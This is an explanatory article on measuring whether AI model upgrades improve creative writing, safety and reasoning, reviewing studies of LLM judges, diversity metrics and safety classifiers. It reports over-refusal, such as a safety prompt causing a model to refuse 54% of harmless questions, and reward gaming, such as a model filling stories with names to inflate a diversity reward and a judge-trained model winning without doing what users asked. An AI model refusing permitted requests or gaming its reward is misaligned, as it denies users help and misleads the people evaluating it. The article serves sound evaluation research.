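A second experiment came closer to what a developer needs. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, had a trained judge rank them, and showed 46 crowd workers the judge's best and worst story for each prompt. The workers chose the judge's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

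Readers disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match their votes, so the fall from 78% to 57% is less alarming than it looks. If 66% of readers prefer the same story in each pair, two readers will agree about as often as Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers did, and a judge that always sided with the majority would match only 66% of individual votes. Compared with that maximum, 57% is weak evidence of skill rather than plain failure, although the judge had an easy task, choosing between the extremes of 64 stories. With only forty prompts, the true figure could also be several points higher or lower.

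### When both texts are competent

Some judges may identify the better story by spotting mistakes in the worse one. That skill is less useful for comparing new assistants, which rarely make grammatical errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove mistakes as a clue. They collected texts by 20 AI models in 51 categories, from poetry to advertising copy, and discarded those with serious errors. Trained annotators scored each remaining text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. It has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

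Fourteen LLM judges picked the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time on average. Sequence classifiers, a common type of reward model that scores a text with a single number, averaged 52.7%. Developers often train assistants with these classifiers, so an average near 50% suggests that such training may do little to improve creative quality beyond removing errors.

The averages hide large differences between judges, though. On the English pairs, guessing would give a score between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from ByteDance, whose researchers led the study, scored 68.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%, so both clearly had some skill. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, which is too low for guessing, so it must have been biased toward texts that the annotators liked less.

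One of the four sequence classifiers, AceMath, was built for mathematics, so its failure at poetry is unsurprising. Its published English results are also identical to another classifier's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of these two classifiers raises the average only from 52.7% to 53.5%, so the main result still holds.

The paper's abstract contrasts these judges with reward models that write out their reasoning and "achieve 81.8% accuracy". Only one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached that figure, and only on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of its type scored between 50% and 63% across the two languages. Written reasoning also didn't reliably help the LLM judges in this test, and it made the trained judges in LitBench worse. The evidence so far supports testing each judge separately rather than trusting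 a judge because it writes out its reasoning.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that judges are highly unstable across genres, because one classifier scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%. Those are the scores that 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11 would give, and with so few poems, much of the difference could be luck. The test also did not fully control for length. The preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so a judge that favoured medium-length texts would have been at a disadvantage.

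LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench produce such different results partly because they compare different kinds of text. LitBench uses Reddit stories, which range from polished to clumsy, while WritingPreferenceBench uses AI texts that have already passed a check for errors. Texts from a modern assistant before and after an upgrade are much more like the WritingPreferenceBench pairs.

### Full marks for every AI story

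Both of those tests asked which of two texts was better. Scoring one story at a time has a further problem with current AI writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers and an LLM judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who wrote it. These are some of the average ratings:

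| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People found the human and AI stories about equally creative. The judge, a Llama model, rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave all 100 of them full marks for creativity. None of these stories came from a Llama model, so the judge preferred AI writing in general, not just its own text.

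However, the judge also gave human stories high scores. They averaged 4.90 on creativity, only a tenth of a point below the AI stories. The larger practical problem is that if an old assistant already gets the maximum score of 5 for every story, a better one can't score higher. This judge could not even rank the five models on creativity.

The judge's scores did vary on the human stories, but they often ranked those stories differently from people's ratings. Tutone and colleagues found a Kendall's tau between the two sets of ratings of 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01, about chance level, for surprise. The judge's surprise scores therefore did not indicate whether people would find a story surprising.

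Noisy human ratings explain some of this. The 115 readers gave only 441 ratings, about 2.2 per story, which makes each story's average an unreliable target for any judge. But the same readers' ratings of elaboration correlated with the judge's, so the judge probably recognises detail better than surprise. People's creativity scores correlated most strongly with novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with its own ratings of surprise.

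The finding that people saw little difference between human and AI stories is less secure. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so some readers probably judged human plots in an AI's prose. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts. Llama 3.3 is an older judge, and newer models may well outperform it.

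Simple formulas did no better than the LLM. Tutone and colleagues tested the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text consists of phrases that don't already appear on the web. Its correlation with people's ratings of creativity was 0.07. Text that was harder for a language model to predict received slightly lower human ratings for effectiveness, which suggests that readers don't necessarily enjoy strange word choices.

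### What LLM judges can check

LLM judges do much better on narrower questions. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, to label short stories, and checked its labels against people's on 100 of them. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. Each figure is an average over seven labels:

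| Label | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| No comments outside the story | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Complete | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| Coherent | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Narrative style | 89.3% | 91.7% |

None of these labels records whether a story is good. A judge can tell that a story has an ending without knowing whether the ending is moving, so the result is compatible with the poor scores on WritingPreferenceBench. It also suggests using an LLM judge to check whether stories meet the request, and people to decide which of the acceptable stories they would rather read.

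Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve, because nearly all the stories in this study were coherent. Cohen's kappa would correct for that, but the paper gives only raw percentages. Genre is a harder test because the judge had to choose among nine options, and on genre it matched people about as well as people matched each other.

A claim that "our judge agrees with people 90% of the time on stories" could be true without measuring agreement about taste. The developer needs to report how often the judge agrees with people on the same question used to compute the win rate.

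### Automated scores and expert votes

Two public rankings of creative writing show how far automated and human verdicts can diverge. One of them, EQ-Bench, ranks models with an LLM judge. In version 3 of its creative-writing test, each model answers 32 prompts three times. Claude Sonnet 4 scores every answer against a rubric, which gives the model a provisional rating. The judge then compares the model's answers with those of similarly rated models and awards the winner on each criterion one to five plus signs.

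EQ-Bench's creator chose prompts that test things models find difficult, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where the characters are. They are meant to expose weaknesses, so that the judge has clearer differences to score, rather than to show each model at its best. This is a sensible way to address the problem of every model getting full marks. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes another ranking of AI stories that has similarly replaced scores from 0 to 10 with pairwise comparisons.

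Surge AI built its rival ranking, Hemingway-bench, from more than 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons by screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers. The prompts include ordinary requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, and harder tasks, such as imitating the Beat poets of the 1950s. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places, and their developers have since replaced all three models.

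Surge reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with its expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". In one example, a user asked for a story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model used four metaphors in its first five sentences, and an expert called the result excessive to the point of parody. Several human judges unanimously preferred the other story, by Gemini 3 Flash. The automated judge preferred the overwritten story on seven of nine criteria, including coherence. It detected the overwriting and favored the Gemini story for avoiding "poetic overload", but its preference on the other criteria outweighed this.

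In another example, a user who was angry with a partner wanted help with a text message. The automated judge praised one answer's "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", which are odd things to praise in a text message. A model trained to score well with this judge would write more ornate and structured prose. The small model that Liu and colleagues trained is a much more extreme case of the same danger. It won nearly every creative-writing comparison without doing what users had asked.

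There are reasons to be cautious about the 43% figure. Surge sells human evaluation, so it benefits if developers distrust automated scores, and it chose the examples. It doesn't give a sample size, and "as little as" implies that agreement was higher in other parts of the analysis. If the 43% came from 100 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 53%, and the judge might be no worse than chance. Roughly 200 comparisons would be needed for 43% to differ significantly from 50%. Surge also says the automated judge was based on Claude 3.7, an older model than the one in version 3, so the figure may not apply to later versions of the test.

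In the notes to an early version of Judgemark, its test of how well LLMs judge creative writing, EQ-Bench acknowledges that each judge scored only 19 pieces by each model, so results varied between runs and the confidence intervals were wide. It also advises readers to take the estimates of self-preference "with a grain of salt".

Surge makes a related complaint about Arena, where it believes many voters spend only a few seconds on each pair. It describes stories in which a character sits in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair. A reader who skims will miss that mistake and may be impressed by the confident prose. Human votes on creative writing are therefore stronger evidence when the tester can show that people read to the end, for example by recording reading times or asking a question about the last scene.

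### Ten stories from one prompt

Even a perfect reader can't tell that an assistant's stories have become less varied by comparing two of them. Suppose many people ask an assistant for a short story about loss. The old version writes a different story each time, while the new one nearly always writes about a retired clockmaker who finds a letter from his late wife. The new version could still win 60% of comparisons, because each voter sees the clockmaker story only once and has no reason to object. A teacher whose thirty students all used the assistant would notice the repetition immediately.

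Training for a higher win rate can encourage repetition. Suppose an assistant can write three stories, which would win 50%, 55% and 60% of comparisons. Its win rate is 55% if it writes each equally often and 60% if it always writes the third. A training program that rewards only wins will therefore push it towards writing the third story every time, even if every judgement is correct.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cite earlier research that attributes much of the sameness in AI writing to training of this kind. They also cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which help from AI made individual stories seem more creative to readers but made the stories more similar to one another.

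To measure diversity, a tester has to generate several stories from the same prompt and score them as a set. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos generated ten for each of 100 prompts. They had their LLM judge label every story's genre, tone and narrative style, and counted how many of the possible types appeared among the ten. They also used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, called the cosine, is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance between two stories is then:

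distance = (1 − cosine) / 2

The diversity of a set of ten stories is the average distance across its 45 pairs. Ten identical stories score 0.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used these measures to test a training method that rewards a model for writing varied stories. The reward for variety counts only if the story first reaches a minimum standard, which includes following the prompt and having a proper ending. These were the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta:

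| Average over sets of ten stories | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Genres, out of 9 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Tones, out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Narrative styles, out of 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Distance between stories | 0.125 | 0.226 |

Stories that people wrote for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, so the original model showed about 42% as much variety as people, and the retrained model 76%. Raising the original model's temperature to 1.2, which makes its wording more random, gave a distance of only 0.138.

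The same LLM judge supplied the genre, tone and style labels for both the training and the test, so the model could have gained on those three measures by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The distance measure is better evidence because the training did not reward it. People also rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts and gave the retrained model 3.9 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for models trained with two earlier methods.

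One of those earlier methods shows why diversity should be measured alongside quality. Its stories had an average distance of 0.236, slightly more than the new method's, but the judge marked only 1.7% of them complete, and people rated their quality 1.8 out of 5, against 4.0 for the new method. Stories that wander off and stop halfway differ from one another, and the distance measure counts those differences the same way as useful variety.

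A model can exploit diversity scores as easily as quality scores. One part of the reward encouraged the model to use different names for people and places in each story. In an early version, the model learned to fill its stories with names, and the number of distinct names in a set of ten stories rose from 28 to 62. The researchers changed the formula so that extra names no longer raised the reward. With the new formula, the model used 26 distinct names per set, and the number that appeared in more than one story fell from 4.7 to 1.5.

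To evaluate an upgrade, a developer can have the old and new assistants each write ten stories per prompt, then publish the change in diversity next to the win rate. Each prompt gives one measurement of diversity per assistant, so 100 prompts give a sample size of 100, even though each assistant writes 1,000 stories. Readers can also compare five stories from each assistant and choose the set they prefer.

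The two results may conflict. If the win rate is 56% but the average distance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12, someone who wants a single story will probably do better with the new assistant, but a novelist who asks for ten ideas in the hope that one will be unexpected may prefer the old assistant.

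## When does a better safety score mean safer answers?

A claim that a new assistant is safer needs two numbers: the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the assistant refuses. Without the second number, an assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score despite being useless.

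Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, measured both for models that take spoken questions. They had a language model rewrite each harmful question as a similar harmless one, so that a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official one. They then tested several ways of making the models safer. One was AdaShield, a set of instructions that tells a model to look for harmful content in the request and refuse if it finds any. These are the results for Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral, on 250 questions of each kind, with an imaginary model that refuses everything added for comparison:

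| Version | Harmful answers to harmful questions | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 (34.0%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| With AdaShield | 6 (2.4%) | 135 (54.0%) |
| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 250 (100%) |

A developer could accurately announce that AdaShield had cut harmful answers by 93%. If a judge compared the versions with and without AdaShield on the harmful questions and picked the safer answer each time, AdaShield would win easily. But a user who wanted an official bank statement would probably prefer the version without AdaShield.

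The choice of harmless questions matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. On another model, Qwen2-Audio, AdaShield raised refusals of the harmless paired questions from 21.6% to 36.0%. On a general test of audio models, whose questions are clearly harmless, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.8%. Measuring over-refusal only on everyday requests would have missed most of the increase.

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "I'm sorry", but also "avoid", "Hello!" and "It's important to note", so a helpful answer that warns of a mistake to avoid counts as a refusal. Some of their refusal rates are therefore probably too high. But the same search matched only one of the original Voxtral-Mini's answers to harmless questions, so the rise to 135 reflects a real change in the answers, even if some of the 135 were not outright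 refusals.

It is tempting to combine the two rates into one score. Lin and colleagues use the balanced refusal rate:

balanced refusal rate = (share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered) / 2

The balanced rate is 50% for a model that refuses everything or nothing. AdaShield lowered Voxtral-Mini's score from 71.4% to 66.4%, so the balanced rate does penalise over-refusal. But it gives both kinds of mistake a fixed weight, however much harm they do in practice. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a new assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests instead of 97% but also refuses 2% of harmless ones instead of 1%. Its balanced rate doesn't change. Over a million requests, it refuses 10 more harmful ones and 9,990 more harmless ones. That is a good trade if the ten answers would have helped someone make a poison, but a very bad one if they would have been mildly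 rude jokes. Readers can judge this only if the developer publishes both rates and describes the requests used to measure them.

### What system cards report

Developers usually publish such results in a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards give a harmless response rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmless answer) and a separate refusal rate for benign requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, reports that Opus 4.5 reached 99.78% but refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

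Assuming the tests were the same, the share of harmful requests that got a bad answer fell from 1.24% to 0.22%, while over-refusal nearly doubled. Both changes are small in absolute terms, and the harmful-request test has almost no room left for improvement. Even if an assistant gives no harmful answers to 300 independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1%.

More recent cards show gains on one rate alongside losses on the other. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the safety results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed. The model rarely refused benign requests, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 5 on coding requests related to cybersecurity. It refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also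 refused more harmless ones. Describing either model only as "safer" or "less safe" would omit one of these changes.

Users may also meet many more refusals than a card suggests. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 in the areas of its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. The two findings cover different subjects. They may also cover different systems, because Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that can block a request whatever the model would have answered. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers block some benign uses and reports fewer such mistakes than when Fable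 5 launched. The over-refusal rate should cover the whole product, because a user with a blocked question goes without an answer whichever program blocked it.

The product can also be safer than the model alone. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, with the company's own safety instructions, than through the API without them. The model's card also describes a weakness that neither rate would show. In some conversations about reducing the harm of a risky activity, the answers were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

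### Apologies and other artefacts

In large safety tests, LLM judges decide whether most answers are harmful. Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge may treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 judges from five model families: Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral.

Trained safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five older models answered them, producing 2,303 pairs of answers, half of them about child sexual abuse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then changed the pairs in five ways that should not affect safety. They added an apology at the start of an answer, cited an invented source, added a closing offer of further help, reworded an answer to make it longer, or swapped the order of the two answers. In one example,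 a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered answer begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplies the tweets.

In the first test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy of that answer and could declare a tie, which was always the correct verdict. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the altered copy safer, minus the share in which it rated the original safer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 points for the apology (98 in the paper's text), so it rated the apologetic copy safer almost every time. Eight other judges scored between 39 and 83 points. Only Command R Plus was nearly neutral, at −2, while the smaller Command R scored −49 because it rated the original safer more often than the apologetic copy.

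This test exaggerates the practical problem. A judge with a very slight preference for apologies may pick the apologetic one of two otherwise identical answers every time, but that preference might never affect its choice between answers that really differ. In a more realistic second test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how far one model's win rate moved when they altered all of its answers. Adding an apology raised the win rate by at most 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo. The order of the answers had the largest effect, up to 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku, but testers can balance that by showing each pair in both orders.

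| Artefact | Preference between near-identical copies | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Invented source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Order (positive favours the first answer) | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

The figures are the lowest and highest among the 11 judges, in percentage points. A 15-point change would raise a 50% win rate to 65%, but only if one model apologised in every answer and the other never did. If a new assistant apologised in 20% more of its answers than the old one, the effect would be about three points, which is still as large as many of the gains developers report.

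The small effect of longer wording is less reassuring than it looks because the judges' instructions showed them how to handle it. One of the two worked examples paired an answer with a wordier version of itself and gave "Tie" as the correct verdict. Neither example included an added apology.

Judges that agreed with people more often were not necessarily harder to sway with an apology. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, and a 66-point preference for apologetic copies. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, 62%, and was the least affected. A judge that always declared a tie would also pass the first test perfectly while agreeing poorly with people. The agreement figures are hard to interpret because, when two answers were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written one, while the judges had to declare a tie.

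Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote. The best jury combined Command R Plus with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, two judges that favoured opposite positions. It was much less sensitive to the artefacts than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced it. The researchers chose its members using results on the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new answers. Both work at Cohere, which makes the Command models.

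All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and an apology may affect a current judge's ratings quite differently. Any developer can easily repeat the first test by adding an apology to each of a few hundred answers and checking whether the judge's rating is still a tie.

### Answers that another judge has flagged

Many safety tests use a model to judge each answer separately, and some use a model trained only for that task. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these specialised judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The answers came from four open models during adversarial tests, which try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

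People labelled 6,642 answers on a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. For the main comparison they selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

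These judges' error rate of almost half applies only to the answers that people labelled. Schwinn and colleagues first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on every answer, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. Most of the rest were plain refusals, and labelling thousands of them would have used up the budget. Leaving them out removed most of the easy cases, including nearly every answer that begins and ends with a refusal.

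For example, suppose a judge classifies 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful answers and 45 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 94.5%. An exact copy of this judge, given only the 135 flagged answers, would flag them all again, so its accuracy would be 50% on a test set drawn from those answers, half harmful and half harmless. The audit therefore shows that checking an answer again with one of the four judges added very little once StrongREJECT had flagged it, but it doesn't show how well the judges perform on answers in general.

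Flagged answers matter, however, because a safety test counts them as failures. Of the answers StrongREJECT flagged, people found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. By these counts, about 78% of the flags were false. The paper prints the percentages reversed, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts are more likely to be right, since Schwinn and colleagues also report that labels grew rarer from 1 to 5.

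False alarms distort a safety score most when a test collects many answers to each request and counts the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them. Even rare mistakes then add up, so a model could appear to fail on nearly every request without giving a single harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, and adjusting the failure rate for the share of flags that are correct.

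Adding more judges of the same kind may not help much. When three of the four judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was often wrong too. One judge was right in only 17% of such cases, compared with about half if the judges had made their mistakes independently. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people.

Some of these disagreements may come from the labelling rules. People labelled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. They did the same if an answer gave some of the requested information, even if it was full of warnings. A judge trained with a narrower definition would label such answers differently without making a mistake. The 6,642 answers respond to only about 100 different requests, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

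### A judge that raises too many alarms

Lin and colleagues checked their own judge on a broader sample. It was a small Mistral model that the makers of SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, had trained to recognise compliance. People labelled 500 answers from five audio models without knowing which model had written each one or what the judge had decided. The sample included answers that the judge had cleared as well as those it had flagged:

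| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers, a sensitivity of 98.4%. It wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86.3%. It agreed with people on 90.8% of the answers, and Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which most researchers would consider very good. Yet the judge labeled 45% of the answers unsafe, while people labeled 37% unsafe.

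All 43 false alarms began with a clear refusal. The model then explained why the request was dangerous, described how to prevent the harm, or suggested a legal alternative. The judge gave too little weight to the refusal and seems to have reacted to the subject of the text. This is nearly the reverse of the apology effect, in which GPT-4 Turbo gave too much weight to an opening apology. Testers therefore can't assume that every safety judge errs in the same direction.

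A judge that overestimates risk can exaggerate a safety improvement as well as understate it, because its false alarms may be more common for one version of a model than for another. Lin and colleagues therefore can't infer, just from their judge's overestimates, that their results understate how much their method improved safety. For example, two assistants might each give harmful answers to 10 of 100 harmful requests. The first refuses the other 90 in a single sentence. The second explains its refusals and suggests alternatives, and the judge wrongly flags 12 of them. If the judge catches all the harmful answers, it reports 10% for the first assistant and 22% for the second, although they are equally safe and the second is more helpful. A developer who trained an assistant with this judge would teach it to refuse curtly.

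In Lin and colleagues' sample, 81% of the flagged answers were truly unsafe, compared with 22% in Schwinn and colleagues' audit. The judges and labelling rules were different, but even a single judge could produce both figures if the share of harmful answers changed. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 37% of the answers were harmful. If only 4% were harmful, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about only 23% of the answers it flagged, because false alarms from the many safe answers would far outnumber correct flags from the few harmful ones. As assistants become safer, a growing share of the failures that a judge reports will therefore be its own mistakes, unless the judge improves as well.

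### What counts as unsafe?

Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards of what is unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to two groups of requests. The first group had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as an estimate of someone's credit score. The second had 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

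The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with one another using Krippendorff's alpha, this time on a scale where 1 is perfect. These are the results in English, with the raw percentage of agreement in brackets:

| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
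| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

On violence and crime, the judges mostly agreed about which answers were safe. On advice and decisions, their raw agreement was 74%, which is no more than chance would produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were generally more lenient. If five judges rate every answer safe and a sixth rates every answer unsafe, ten of the fifteen pairs of judges agree completely, even though no rating depends on what the answer contains.

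Haiku's strictness isn't necessarily a mistake, because some banks would want an assistant to refuse to estimate a credit score, while others would want an estimate with a warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so their results show that the judges apply different standards but not which standard is best. Still, a developer could greatly change an assistant's safety score on financial advice by switching judges.

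The judges were also better at noticing what an answer contained than what it lacked. GPT-4o-mini often gave a definite answer with no disclaimer, such as a predicted credit score of 700 to 750. In a sample of judgments that the researchers read, Gemini often overlooked the missing warning. In one case it rated an English answer safe but rated the Hindi translation unsafe for having no warning. In other cases it mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the answer safe.

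Narrower questions could reduce some of these problems. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether an answer contains a specific kind of content, such as misinformation, instead of which of two answers is safer. The table partly supports this idea. The judges agreed well on whether an answer to a violent request was a refusal, which they could see in the text. They agreed poorly on whether financial advice carried enough warning, which required a standard that the question did not supply.

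### Whose policy does the judge apply?

A developer can try to settle such disagreements by putting a safety policy in the judge's instructions. This works only if the judge follows the policy when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety models.

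Alloula and colleagues' main test used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, which people had labelled by subject and severity. The standard policy allowed neutral information on sensitive subjects, apart from child sexual abuse, and prohibited harmful content. The researchers wrote two variants of this policy. The first classed all discussion of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The second classed any mention of a listed subject as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. The researchers could work out the correct verdict under each policy from the labels.

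The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but on average they changed only about 5%, and their accuracy fell by as much as 15 points. Removing the policy from the instructions changed their accuracy under the standard policy by at most two points. High agreement with people under an ordinary policy is therefore weak evidence that a judge is using that policy, since the judge may have learned a similar one in training.

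The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule. When the policy classed any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, most of them labelled texts about sport with more than 95% accuracy. They were less accurate when the rule contradicted how they usually judge safety. The Claude models mislabelled 15% to 35% of harmful requests that mentioned no sport, which this policy classed as safe.

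Alloula and colleagues took the word "safe" out of the instructions and instead asked the judges to sort requests into categories A and B, defined by the same policies. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the two variants, although still fewer than they should have. The new instructions also spelled out, subject by subject, which content belonged in each category, so clearer wording may explain part of the improvement. Either way, a developer with an unusual policy could try this with very little effort.

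Worked examples were much less useful. Adding two to four to the instructions barely improved the judges' results on these requests, and swapping the examples' labels barely worsened them, which suggests that the judges mostly ignored the examples. Background information did help when it was new to the judges. On 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2025, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.06. The judges seem to use new facts more readily than a new definition of harm.

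Judges differed widely in how much they responded to a changed policy, with GPT-5.2 among the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Neither a judge's accuracy nor its use of background information predicted how well it would adapt. Alloula and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Weng and colleagues, in which some of the four judges tested did adapt when a strict policy became more lenient. The judges in the main test had to reply with only a label, and some might do better if they could first work through the policy in writing.

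The practical risk is greatest for products whose policy differs from that of a general chatbot. Suppose a company makes an assistant for crime novelists and allows violent scenes. If its judge changes only a third of the verdicts that the policy requires it to change, the safety score may fall when a new version writes more convincing murders and rise when a new version refuses to write them. Before comparing assistants, the company can check for this problem by collecting scenes that its policy allows but a general chatbot's would prohibit, and counting how many the judge accepts.

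## How can a gain in reasoning be separated from a more convincing answer?

An assistant can win more votes on reasoning questions by getting more of them right or by explaining itself more persuasively. If the questions have known answers, a developer can tell these apart by sorting the comparisons according to which assistant was right. Suppose an old and a new assistant answer the same 1,000 questions:

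| Who was right | Questions | Judge preferred the new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 650 | 390 |
| Neither | 250 | 150 |
| Only the new one | 52 | 39 |
| Only the old one | 48 | 12 |

The new assistant wins 591 comparisons (59.1%), but it answers only four more questions correctly than the old one (702 against 698). Of its 91 wins beyond an even split, 90 come from questions that both assistants got right or both got wrong.

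Clearer explanations of right answers are a real benefit to users. The 60% win rate on questions that both assistants got wrong is more worrying, because the new assistant may have become more persuasive when it is mistaken. (Its mistakes may also have become smaller, which someone would have to read the answers to find out.)

### The checks in order of strength

To sort answers this way, a developer has to know which ones are right, and some ways of finding out are much more reliable than others:

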